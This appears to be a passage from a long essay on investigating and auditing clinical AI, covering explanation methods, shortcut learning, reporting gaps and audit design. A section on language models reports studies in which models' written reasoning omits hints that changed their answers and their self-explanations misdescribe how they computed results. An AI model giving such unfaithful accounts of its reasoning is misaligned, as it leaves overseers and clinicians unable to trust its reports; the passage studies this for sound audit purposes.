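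An NHS case illustrates the difference. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, from the Substack newsletter rationals, describes a healthy man in London who was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, and an AI tool's summary of the visit falsely listed heart disease, diabetes and medication. A member of staff noticed problems in the draft but was distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. An NHS representative called it "a one-off case of human error".

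That phrase explains how the summary got into the record but not why the software invented a diagnosis. An investigation of the software alone would miss the distraction and a screen that made it possible to save the wrong version.

Official incident data often fail to separate device failures from user errors. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a US database of device problems held 275 reports on one blood glucose monitor, 231 of them labeled "malfunction". Many of these reports attributed the problem to the user, who in one case had used expired test strips. Counting the reports would therefore overstate how often the device failed.

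For the vasopressor case, a full list of causes might look like this:

| Where | What went wrong | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Data feed** | It passed on lactate without converting the unit. | Check units whenever a device changes. |
| **Model** | It treated frequent testing as a sign of danger and had no input for valve disease. | Retrain it, and warn doctors about valve disease until then. |
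| **Screen** | It showed "high lactate" without the value. | Show the value, unit and time. |
| **Staffing** | One doctor was covering two units. | Require a second person's approval for large dose increases. |
| **Organisation** | The team that installed the analyser did not tell the team responsible for the adviser. | Notify both teams of every change. |

Only the data feed and the model explain the output. Each of the other three was a chance for the hospital to stop it. Correcting the unit alone would prevent this exact error but leave the ward just as exposed to other errors.

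The organisational cause is realistic. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* found that digital safety teams and patient safety teams in England may work separately and have little ability to share information, and that hospitals rely on informal networks to pass on safety concerns. A hospital in that position could finish a careful investigation of its adviser while another hospital with the same analyser kept giving patients too much noradrenaline.

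## How far an explanation produced after an incident can be trusted

In the vasopressor case, SHAP gave lactate the highest score, and reruns then confirmed that the lactate error had caused most of the dose increase. An investigator who stopped at the scores and reported that the adviser raised the dose because of the lactate would have been largely right, but she could not have known that from the scores alone. They come from a separate calculation about the model, which can be misleading.

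### What an explanation can leave out or get wrong

Post-hoc methods usually approximate the model, as LIME does with a linear formula. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared LIME and SHAP on models that received age in bands instead of as a continuous number. The output of such a model can jump when a patient moves into the next age band but stay constant as the patient ages within a band. LIME's linear approximation may hide the jump, so an investigator might not notice that the recommendation changed because the patient had moved into a new band.

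The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the problem is unavoidable. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she argues that an explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. The argument is strong against any short summary of a whole complex model, but weaker against a narrow claim about one output. For example, "Correcting the lactate lowers the dose from 0.40 to 0.20" is exactly true of the adviser, even though it covers almost none of its behaviour.

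A plausible explanation isn't evidence that the model learned any medicine. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used breast cancer data to train one classifier properly, to 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

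An explanation is also limited to the model's inputs, which did not include the leaking valve. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a disease that smoking causes. If the training data include age but not smoking, the explanation may point to age.

Even a faithful explanation describes the model, not the patient. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, gives the example of software that looks for brain tumours on scans. An explanation tool called ReX searched each image for the parts that were enough to make the model report cancer. On one scan, those parts largely coincided with the tumour. On another, the model's answer was also correct, but it had used the patient's eyeball. The eyeball caused the model's answer but not the tumour. An investigator who expects explanations to make medical sense might dismiss this one as a glitch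 and miss important evidence that the model had relied on the wrong part of the image.

### How two methods can rank the same inputs differently

Explanations can conflict even when every calculation is correct. Take an invented sepsis score that is simple enough to work out by hand:

**Score = 4 × lactate + 0.2 × heart rate**

A patient has a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 130, so the score is 12 + 26 = 38. The table shows three ways to attribute it.

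| What the method measures | Lactate | Heart rate | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the score if the input rises by one unit | 4 | 0.2 | Lactate |
| Contribution compared with the average hospital patient (lactate 2, heart rate 80) | +4 | +10 | Heart rate |
| Contribution compared with the average patient who has a rapid heart rhythm (lactate 1, heart rate 120) | +8 | +2 | Lactate |

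The first row uses a gradient method, which measures sensitivity. The other two use the SHAP formula for a linear model, which multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the patient's value and the average. All three rows are correct. Heart rate is the main reason this patient scores higher than an ordinary patient, and lactate is the main reason she scores higher than other people with a fast heart rate.

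Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most disagreement between methods arises in this way, and not because some explanations are better than others. They trained a neural network on artificial data in which they knew the effect of every input, then applied the main families of attribution methods. An input could matter a great deal relative to one reference value and little or not at all relative to another. A more sophisticated method cannot always remove the conflict. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy both a local notion of importance, based on how the model responds near the input, and a global one that accounts for the complete output.

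In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They did not mind if the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. They worried when the methods ranked different inputs as most important, put the top inputs in a different order, or disagreed about whether an input had raised or lowered the prediction.

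The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Explanation methods disagree more on some medical models than on others. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compared the five inputs that SHAP and LIME each ranked as most important. The two lists shared between one and four inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. They overlapped most for a random forest (four inputs on average) and least for logistic regression (2.5), so a simple model did not guarantee agreement. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME both put the heart's pumping function, diabetes and age in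 their top three.

Running the same method twice on the same case can also produce different scores. This can happen with LIME because it generates its altered patients at random. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME's scores for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. An investigator who runs LIME only once may be reporting a result of chance. Repeating the calculation 50 times would show how much the scores vary, and an investigator with weeks to work has time to do it.

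### Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects

An investigator's hardest task is finding a fault she hasn't thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help with this when the fault is reliance on a spurious cue, something that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. They planted the cues themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation would look like.

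In one dataset, the model estimated bone age from hand X-rays. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto all the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to rely on it. To confirm this, they added the tag to other X-rays and counted how often the model switched its answer to "pre-puberty". A model counted as reliant if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. They repeated this with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

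When the X-ray contained the tag, four attribution methods highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the correct explanation, they scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the hand X-rays. But they also highlighted the tag for a normal model that ignored it, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61. An investigator who saw the second set of maps could easily have concluded that a sound model relied on the tag. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

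The maps were no more useful to someone who had only X-rays without the tag and so had no reason to suspect it. In that situation, none of the methods conclusively revealed that the model had learned a shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. Among those without the warning, the median rating for a model that relied on such a cue was 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds tested. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but they did not lead these participants to reject the model. Among those with the warning, only the group that used a concept method rejected it, with a median rating of 2. A concept method measures how strongly a feature that the user names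 in advance affects the model's answers.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some of them may be able to detect it. The approach depends on comparing explanations from models that use a shortcut with explanations from models that don't. But a hospital investigating one incident will rarely have a shortcut-free version of the adviser to compare.

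These experiments all used images. Unexpected cues may be easier to find in a patient's record, where the inputs have names. An attribution for the vasopressor dose lists "number of lactate tests in the past six hours", so the investigator can notice that input and question it without having suspected it beforehand. The list helps less if the cue is spread across many inputs, or if she sees a familiar name and assumes the model uses it for a good reason.

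### The COVID-19 X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) describes the best-known medical case in which explanations helped to expose shortcuts. One of the shortcuts was the letter "R" beside the patient.

The researchers built COVID-19 detectors using the same method as other groups whose detectors had appeared accurate. They took X-rays of infected patients from one collection, mostly figures from scientific papers, and X-rays of uninfected patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as lettering style, would therefore perfectly distinguish infected from uninfected patients. On X-rays from a Spanish region, the detectors lost half their predictive performance.

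Saliency maps gave the first indication of why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking left and right, arrows that someone had added, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected patients, and the reverse. This network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also often added or removed the letters.

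This was evidence only of what a model could use, so DeGrave and colleagues tested what their models did use by swapping the letters between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the letters typical of infected patients, and fell for the other. As a control, they swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect.

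This contradicts Adebayo and colleagues less than it first seems to. The researchers already had good reason to suspect a shortcut, because of how the data had been assembled and how badly the models performed elsewhere. An earlier study had also found pneumonia models that used text on X-rays. The cue was visible in the images they examined. Under those conditions, Adebayo and colleagues would also expect attribution maps to help.

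DeGrave and colleagues found that the models used the patient's positioning as a shortcut, and that this shortcut still worked in the Spanish data. A model can therefore pass a test at another hospital partly for the wrong reasons, which is one argument for investigators to keep using explanation methods.

### One case or the model in general

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that explanations of single cases are useful, but they accept a role for explanation methods in examining a model's general behaviour, including in audits. Cinà, Röber and colleagues, in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), summarise the reason for their doubt about single cases: a user often cannot tell whether such an explanation is sensible, and relies on intuition that the explanation does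 not support.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so if a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Body mass index and blood glucose are meaningful on their own, and a clinician who learns that they drove a prediction can consider whether they should have. She may be the first to notice a fault that affects many patients.

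The reply is convincing about what the words mean, but the score next to a clear label can still be wrong. The label "lactate" is clear, but the doctor in the vasopressor case misunderstood it because the screen did not show the value.

An investigation starts with a single case, and Ghassemi and colleagues trust explanations of single cases least. The investigator can avoid some of their criticism by treating the explanation as a claim about many cases and checking it against other patients. If frequent testing really raises the dose, it should do so for them too.

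### When the developer and the examiner want different things

An explanation can be wrong even when its provider is honest, but Bordt and colleagues also consider providers that would rather not reveal a fault. They call a situation cooperative if everyone wants the best possible system, and adversarial if the provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposed interests. They count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", and give the example of a company that develops skin cancer software closely with the doctors who will use it. After a patient is harmed, the interests of that company and those doctors may conflict.

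Their argument has two parts. The first is that a complicated model has no unique true reason for an output, so the provider can choose among many defensible explanations without lying. They demonstrate how much choice there is:

- Four methods explained the same prediction by the same model, and SHAP gave a large score to one input while another method put a different input first.
- On a standard credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another.
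- Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.

The provider can also shape the explanation by changing the comparison group. In the invented sepsis score, a developer who wanted to draw attention away from lactate could compare the patient with the average hospital patient and truthfully report that heart rate mattered most.

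To check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner has to be able to enter data and see what comes out. Once she can do that, she no longer needs the explanation, because she can test the model directly for the behaviour that worries her, using cases she has chosen. Access to the source code and training data would let her rule out crude manipulation, but she still could not pick out the correct one from several reasonable explanations, because no single explanation is correct.

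The first part seems right about attributions, but it doesn't apply to every kind of explanation. For example, when the investigator corrects the lactate, the developer's interests have no effect on whether the dose falls to 0.20.

The second part is persuasive about explanations the developer supplies. But it goes too far if it means explanation methods are useless to an examiner, because she still has to decide what to test. An adviser with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs that might interact, and SHAP could help her choose where to begin. Bordt and colleagues allow for this, accepting that an examiner's tests may resemble some explanation methods and insisting only that she design and run them herself. They also say more research is needed on how much she could establish just by querying the system.

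### The defence of approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model and may fail to reveal spurious cues, but deny that this makes the explanations worthless. Human experts rarely describe the process in their brains that led to a judgement, yet other people rely on their explanations. Science also uses idealised models that are literally false but help people understand the world. An explanation could likewise help a doctor predict how the software will respond to different data, even if it leaves out most of the calculation.

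They also argue that an explanation can help justify a clinician's decision when she combines it with other information, such as how reliable the system is, who designed it, and which patients it is known to handle badly. They point out that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, so critics should not hold software to a higher standard.

This is a good defence of explanations for doctors, but it helps investigators less, as one of the paper's examples shows. A manager turns down an improvement to an organisation's computer systems and cites the budget, but the real reason is that the change would affect the manager's job. Lack of money may still be a good justification for the decision, but the manager would refuse even if the money were available.

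A good justification may be enough for a doctor deciding on a dose, but an investigator wants to change what happens next time, so she needs the reason that, had it been different, would have changed the output. If she gets a justification that didn't affect the output, like the budget excuse, the hospital will correct the wrong thing and the adviser will keep recommending dangerous doses.

Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations to reduce the risk that one of them misleads. This can work when the explanations are noisy answers to the same question, such as repeated runs of LIME, but it works badly when they answer different questions. For example, averaging the two comparisons in the invented sepsis score gives lactate +6 and heart rate +6, a tie that is wrong for both comparison groups.

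### Asking a language model for its reasons

With a language model, the investigator can instead read the reasoning it wrote or ask it what happened. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

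Those models are old now, and a newer model's explanations might mention more of what influenced its answers. Reasoning may also be more faithful on problems that a model cannot solve without writing out the steps. Still, the experiment is close to a realistic clinical failure in which a doctor types her suspected diagnosis into the notes, the model adopts it, and the written rationale cites only the blood tests.

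Everett and colleagues found a clinical example of this. GPT-4 was supposed to analyze cases independently, but its analyses often echoed the physicians' own diagnoses. A reader could not have told how much of an analysis came from the case and how much from the physician.

Asking the model afterwards is less reliable. A language model does not keep a record of its calculation that it can look up weeks later. It receives the question, and perhaps a transcript of the earlier conversation, and generates a new answer that fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at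 school.

A language model can even give good reasons for an answer it did not produce. In the skin trial by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 did this for an image model's diagnoses, including the wrong ones. An investigator who asks a hospital's language model why it recommended a drug may therefore get a fluent answer even if an older version of the model made the recommendation.

She can learn more by changing the record and running the original version of the AI again. If it recommends the drug in 45 of 50 runs when the notes contain the doctor's suspicion, and in 5 of 50 when they don't, the suspicion affected the advice, even if the written rationale doesn't mention it.

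### What would corroborate an explanation

Agreement between methods is the easiest corroboration to get, but it is weak. The heart failure study treats agreement on the top three inputs as strong evidence that they are the core predictors. Agreement does make it less likely that the result is a quirk of one method, but SHAP and LIME both work by altering inputs and measuring how the same model's output changes, so they can share a weakness. Both may test combinations that no real patient would have, such as a newborn's weight with an adult's blood pressure, and the model's outputs for those combinations may have little to do with its outputs for real patients.

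Changing the suspected cause gives better evidence, especially with a control. Swapping the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays was convincing because swapping random patches had less effect. In the vasopressor case, correcting the lactate lowered the recommended dose by 0.20. The investigator could also replace other inputs, one at a time, with values from similar patients. If most of those replacements changed the dose by only 0.01 or 0.02, she could rule out that the adviser's dose shifts this much whenever any input changes.

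According to Adebayo and colleagues, an investigator who wants to confirm that a model relies on a visible cue needs images that contain the cue, and should ask for an explanation of the particular answer the cue is supposed to favour. A clean map for an image without the cue does not show that the model ignores the cue when it is present.

She should also use the explanation to predict something she has not yet checked. If the unit error was to blame, repairing the data feed should change dose recommendations only for patients tested on the new analyser. She should write this prediction down before checking it, because almost any result can seem to fit an explanation afterwards. If the repair also changes recommendations for patients tested on the old analyser, either it did more than correct the unit or her account of the fault was incomplete.

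Some explanations will remain uncertain. The investigator can report that the adviser had no information about the leaking valve, and anyone can check this in its list of inputs. But until someone builds a version that has that information, the investigator can only guess whether it would have led the adviser to recommend a lower dose.

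## Designing an audit of clinical AI

The hospital investigated the vasopressor recommendation because fluid built up in the patient's lungs. If the same unit error had raised the dose for a patient with a healthy heart, the extra drug might have caused no obvious harm, and the adviser would have kept misreading lactate. An audit is a planned examination of how an algorithm and its users behave and fail, and a hospital can start one before anyone is hurt.

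### Why waiting for incidents is not enough

Adverse event reports cover few of the AI devices on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 489 such reports in the United States, involving 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other devices may have worked well, or nobody may have reported their faults.

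Staff probably under-report problems with clinical AI. Of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described in *From model failure to system harm* (2026), 16% involved harm and only 4% near misses. Near misses are probably more common than injuries on a ward, so staff seem to report few of them. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024), problems with medical devices in general can go unreported because staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where people seldom report anything. The connection is especially easy to miss with an AI adviser, because a wrong dose looks like the doctor's own decision.

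Existing reports can be hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2026) searched several regulators' databases and had to screen records by hand, because the device naming system has no codes for AI.

Even reports of clinical trials, in which researchers follow patients closely, often don't explain how the AI's errors would be identified and analysed, according to *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025), which covered 35 trials. Only two of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* had planned structured monitoring of adverse events. They relied mainly on patients' reports of side effects, but a patient is unlikely to know that software gave her doctor bad advice.

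Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices in Randomized Controlled Trials*, set out to count AI errors and harms across all randomized trials of these devices. They screened 11,913 papers, selected 423 for full reading and planned to finish the analysis in July 2024. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so there is still no pooled estimate from trials of how often these errors hurt patients.

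### Defining the scope and mapping the system

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the best-known method for hospitals to audit clinical AI. It adapts a general procedure for auditing AI and illustrates the adapted version with software that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

They define an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, or a correct output that the algorithm clearly reached by a flawed route. They include the second kind because the flaw is likely to cause mistakes later. By this definition, the software that correctly reported a brain tumour because of the patient's eyeball made an error. A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions.

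The auditors first write down what the software is for and what it should improve. The hip fracture detector was meant to find fractures so that patients could go straight to the orthopaedic team, which should lead to earlier surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also name any outcome so serious that it should never happen. For the dosing adviser, this might be a steep vasopressor increase in a patient whose blood pressure is already above target. If the written purpose does not match how doctors use the software, the auditors know where to look for errors.

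They then map the data's path through the software and the patient's path through the hospital. A map of the dosing adviser would run from the blood analyser through the data feed to the model and the screen, and on to the doctor who signs the order and the nurse who gives the drug. Drawing it would raise the question of who tells the adviser's team when the ward gets a new analyser.

Next, the auditors collect documents and data, including the model's version, earlier test results, any explanations from those tests, and a description of the training data. Liu and colleagues consider access to the training data itself a low priority, because errors on that data often have little to do with errors in use. A good description is usually enough to show, for instance, that few of the training patients had valve disease.

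### Ranking the ways it could fail

To decide what to test first, the auditors use failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. They list everything that could go wrong and score each item on how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to catch in time. Multiplying the three scores gives each item a risk priority number.

The table scores the unit error this way before and after two repairs: an automatic unit check on the data feed, and a screen that shows the lactate value with its unit. The scores are invented. Severity and occurrence use the scales from the hip fracture audit. A severity of 4 means possible injury or death. An occurrence of 4 means several times a day, and 1 means at most once in six months. A detection score of 4 means staff would probably miss the error.

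| Lactate arrives in the wrong unit | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 | 4 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 1 |
| Detection | 4 | 2 |
| **Risk priority number** | **64** | **8** |

The repairs make the error rarer and easier to catch, but no less dangerous when it gets through.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or using it to set a threshold for acceptable risk. A trivial display fault with a severity of 1, an occurrence of 4 and a detection score of 2 would get an 8, the same as a rare error that could kill someone. The number is useful for deciding the order of work, provided someone also looks at severity on its own.

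How hard a failure is to detect can dominate its ranking. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024) gave a faulty prediction caused by an unstable model a score of 240, and one caused by a hardware failure a score of 5. The unstable model received the maximum detection score of 10 because staff would have almost no way of noticing the fault, while hardware failures are obvious. The auditors of the hip fracture detector left out detection scores because most of the system's possible failures were hard to notice and would have received the same score.

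### Testing for errors

Testing starts with the system's known mistakes. In the hip fracture audit, the auditors looked for patterns in the detector's errors and noticed that many involved patients with abnormal bones or joints. Nobody had labelled these abnormalities in the data, so the auditors labelled every case that had them. The detector was wrong in 50% of these cases, compared with 2.5% overall.

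Explanation methods can help at this stage by suggesting what the errors have in common. Liu and colleagues consider these methods useful for exploration but weak evidence of risk on their own. Their view is consistent with the experiments with planted cues on X-rays.

The auditors also compare the system's performance across groups chosen in advance. Some are standard groups, such as age, sex, ethnicity and hospital. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for eye-screening software that correctly cleared 92.2% of eyes needing no referral at one clinic, but only 73.3% in two population studies in Singapore. Choosing other groups requires medical knowledge. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one model for finding a collapsed lung on chest X-rays scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 on those who did not. A drain is the treatment for a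 collapsed lung, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Comparing many groups produces false leads. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level and none of them really differs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a difference between groups as a finding to confirm in a larger sample.

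Finally, the auditors try to make the software fail. They can give the dosing adviser a lactate result in the wrong unit, a day-old blood pressure reading or the record of a patient with no recent tests, and see what it recommends. If they had done this before the new analyser arrived, they could have found the fault without exposing a patient to it.

### What should trigger a review

Harm is an obvious reason to review a case, but a hospital can set other triggers in advance:

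- a near miss or a complaint
- an override for which the clinician gave a medical reason
- an unusually large recommendation, such as one that doubles a dose
- an update to the model, or a change to a device or data feed that supplies it
- a sudden change in the inputs, the recommendations or the override rate
- a fixed date for the next audit

Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI in Diagnostic Imaging*, recommend logging every case in which a clinician changes or discards the AI's result. A change in how often this happens can reveal a problem that no single case would show. It may also reveal differences between doctors or a need for training. But they caution that every automatic indicator produces false alarms that someone has to check.

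A hospital can also agree in advance on a hard stop, a minimum level of performance below which it withdraws the software immediately. This avoids an argument during a crisis, but chance alone can trigger the stop. Suppose 10% of the software's suggestions are bad, a rate the hospital accepts, and the hospital will withdraw the software if a monthly review of 100 random cases finds 15 or more bad suggestions. Chance would trigger the stop in about 7% of months, so the hospital would have a 60% chance of withdrawing acceptable software within a year. A safer rule might suspend the software immediately after an event that should never happen, but require a larger sample before acting on average performance. Liu and colleagues point out that sudden withdrawal can also harm patients.

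### Why harmful cases give a distorted picture

Suppose doctors use the adviser 1,000 times. As in the first version of the earlier worked example, 90% of its suggestions are good, and doctors reject 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Some patients come to harm, whether or not the advice caused it.

| | Cases | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, accepted | 40 | 10 |
| Bad advice, rejected | 60 | 3 |
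| Good advice, accepted | 810 | 8 |
| Good advice, rejected | 90 | 4 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **25** |

A hospital that reviewed only the 25 harmed patients would find bad advice in 13 cases and might conclude that the adviser was wrong half the time, although the true figure is 10%. It would also find that doctors had accepted 10 of those 13 bad suggestions, or 77%, although they accept 40% of bad suggestions overall. Accepting bad advice makes harm more likely, so cases in which doctors accepted it are overrepresented among the harmed patients. The hospital would miss the 30 cases in which doctors accepted bad advice and the patient was not harmed.

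A random sample of 100 cases would give unbiased but imprecise estimates. If 10 of the 100 suggestions were bad, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The sample would typically include only two or three harmed patients, and it would have an 82% chance of missing a fault that affects one suggestion in 500.

It is better to review all 25 harmed patients and a random 100 of the other 975. Each randomly chosen case then stands for 9.75 cases. If 9 of those 100 involve bad advice, as do 13 of the harmed patients' cases, the estimate is 9 × 9.75 + 13, or about 101 bad suggestions in 1,000, which is very close to the truth. Lundström and Lindvall also mention choosing more cases from types with a higher risk of error. This works well as long as the auditors record each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

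### Who audits, and with what access

Liu and colleagues leave open who should conduct the audit, but recommend that developers and hospital staff do it together. Developers understand the model and can change it, but they have an interest in a favourable result. Hospital staff know the patients and the ward but may lack the technical skills, and Liu and colleagues note that clinicians with suitable training are rare. Small hospitals will find the work hardest, and Lundström and Lindvall suggest that care providers collaborate.

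Auditors with white box access can inspect the model's code and parameters, but companies rarely allow it. Auditors with black box access can submit cases and see the outputs. Liu and colleagues think black box access provides most of the same benefit, and want developers to offer it to every hospital. It also lets auditors design and run their own tests, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, instead of depending on the developer's explanations.

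Privacy rules can also limit which systems an audit can test. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, audited seven AI systems on hospital admissions. They could not run GPT-5.6 Sol on records from MIMIC-IV, a US research database, because the database's terms prohibit sending patients' text to public model services. They observe that the systems hospitals are most likely to buy are therefore the hardest to examine on such data.

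### Whether reviewers should know the outcome

Hiding the outcome from reviewers limits hindsight bias, but they may then overlook a risk that the later diagnosis would have made obvious.

Chen and colleagues told their reviewers the patient's final diagnosis but hid which AI system had made each decision, any evidence that arrived later, and what the real clinicians did. They also had a language model score every decision, with instructions that included safeguards against hindsight, such as not penalising a system for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supported it. These measures probably reduce hindsight bias, but a reviewer who has seen the diagnosis cannot completely forget it.

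A hospital could do the review in two steps. Reviewers would first rate the advice using only what the doctor could have known at the time, and lock in that rating. They would then learn the outcome and add anything they had missed. In another part of their study, Chen and colleagues similarly had reviewers lock in their ratings before seeing the correction an AI system had received.

Even careful reviewers may disagree about how harmful an error could be. When ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether each could cause moderate or severe harm was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An audit with one reviewer per case may largely measure that person's threshold for concern. Chen and colleagues used three reviewers for each decision and sent the widest disagreements to a senior physician.

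Using a language model as the reviewer saves labour but can change the result. The automated judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians rated 23.5% that way. A hospital could use the model to screen every case, then have clinicians rate a random sample and use their ratings to correct the overall rate, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Auditing the team

The audit also needs at least three measures of the team: the share of bad advice that doctors accept, the share of good advice that they reject, and the time they take. In the table of 1,000 cases, the first two are 40% and 10%. Reporting only the doctors' overall acceptance rate of 85% would hide both figures.

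*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language-model adviser. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In another 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was absent from the final version.

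Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 917 visits (62%), even though the advice nearly always matched local guidelines. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, so the 62% may overstate how often clinicians rejected good advice. Likewise, some clinicians who gave a harmful treatment suggested by the software may have already planned to give it. To determine whether the advice influenced a decision, the audit needs a record of the clinician's plan before she saw the advice. The better screen for the vasopressor case would collect this automatically, because the doctor enters her intended dose first.

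An audit should measure how long decisions take, because safety checks can slow doctors down. Suppose a new explanation lowers the share of bad advice that doctors accept from 40% to 35%, but adds two minutes to every decision. If 100 of 1,000 suggestions are bad, doctors would accept five fewer bad ones and spend about 33 more hours at the screen. That might be worthwhile for vasopressor doses but not for reminders about vitamin tablets. Very short times can also be a warning sign. If doctors typically sign large dose increases within four seconds, they are probably not reading the explanation.

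Auditors also need to know how doctors perform without the software. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals rarely monitor this outside a few programmes, such as UK screening for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease. Without that baseline, a hospital might withdraw software that makes mistakes but still leaves patients better off.

### Auditing every step of a case

Chen and colleagues tested how AI systems managed cases as they unfolded, whereas most tests of diagnostic AI score only the final answer. The researchers divided 300 cases into 1,298 decision points and at each one gave the system only the information available by then. The cases came from a Chinese cardiology department, MIMIC-IV, and a public set of teaching cases called ASCENT. Clinicians rated the potential harm of each decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and the researchers weighted the ratings to represent all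 the runs.

| Source of cases | Average decision points per case | Runs with an acceptable final diagnosis that included a potentially harmful decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 5.8 | 76.2% |
| ASCENT | 2.7 | 39.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese hospital cases, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Across the systems, the most common failure was omitting an urgent action. The last decision before discharge was potentially harmful slightly more often (29%) than the first one at admission (23%).

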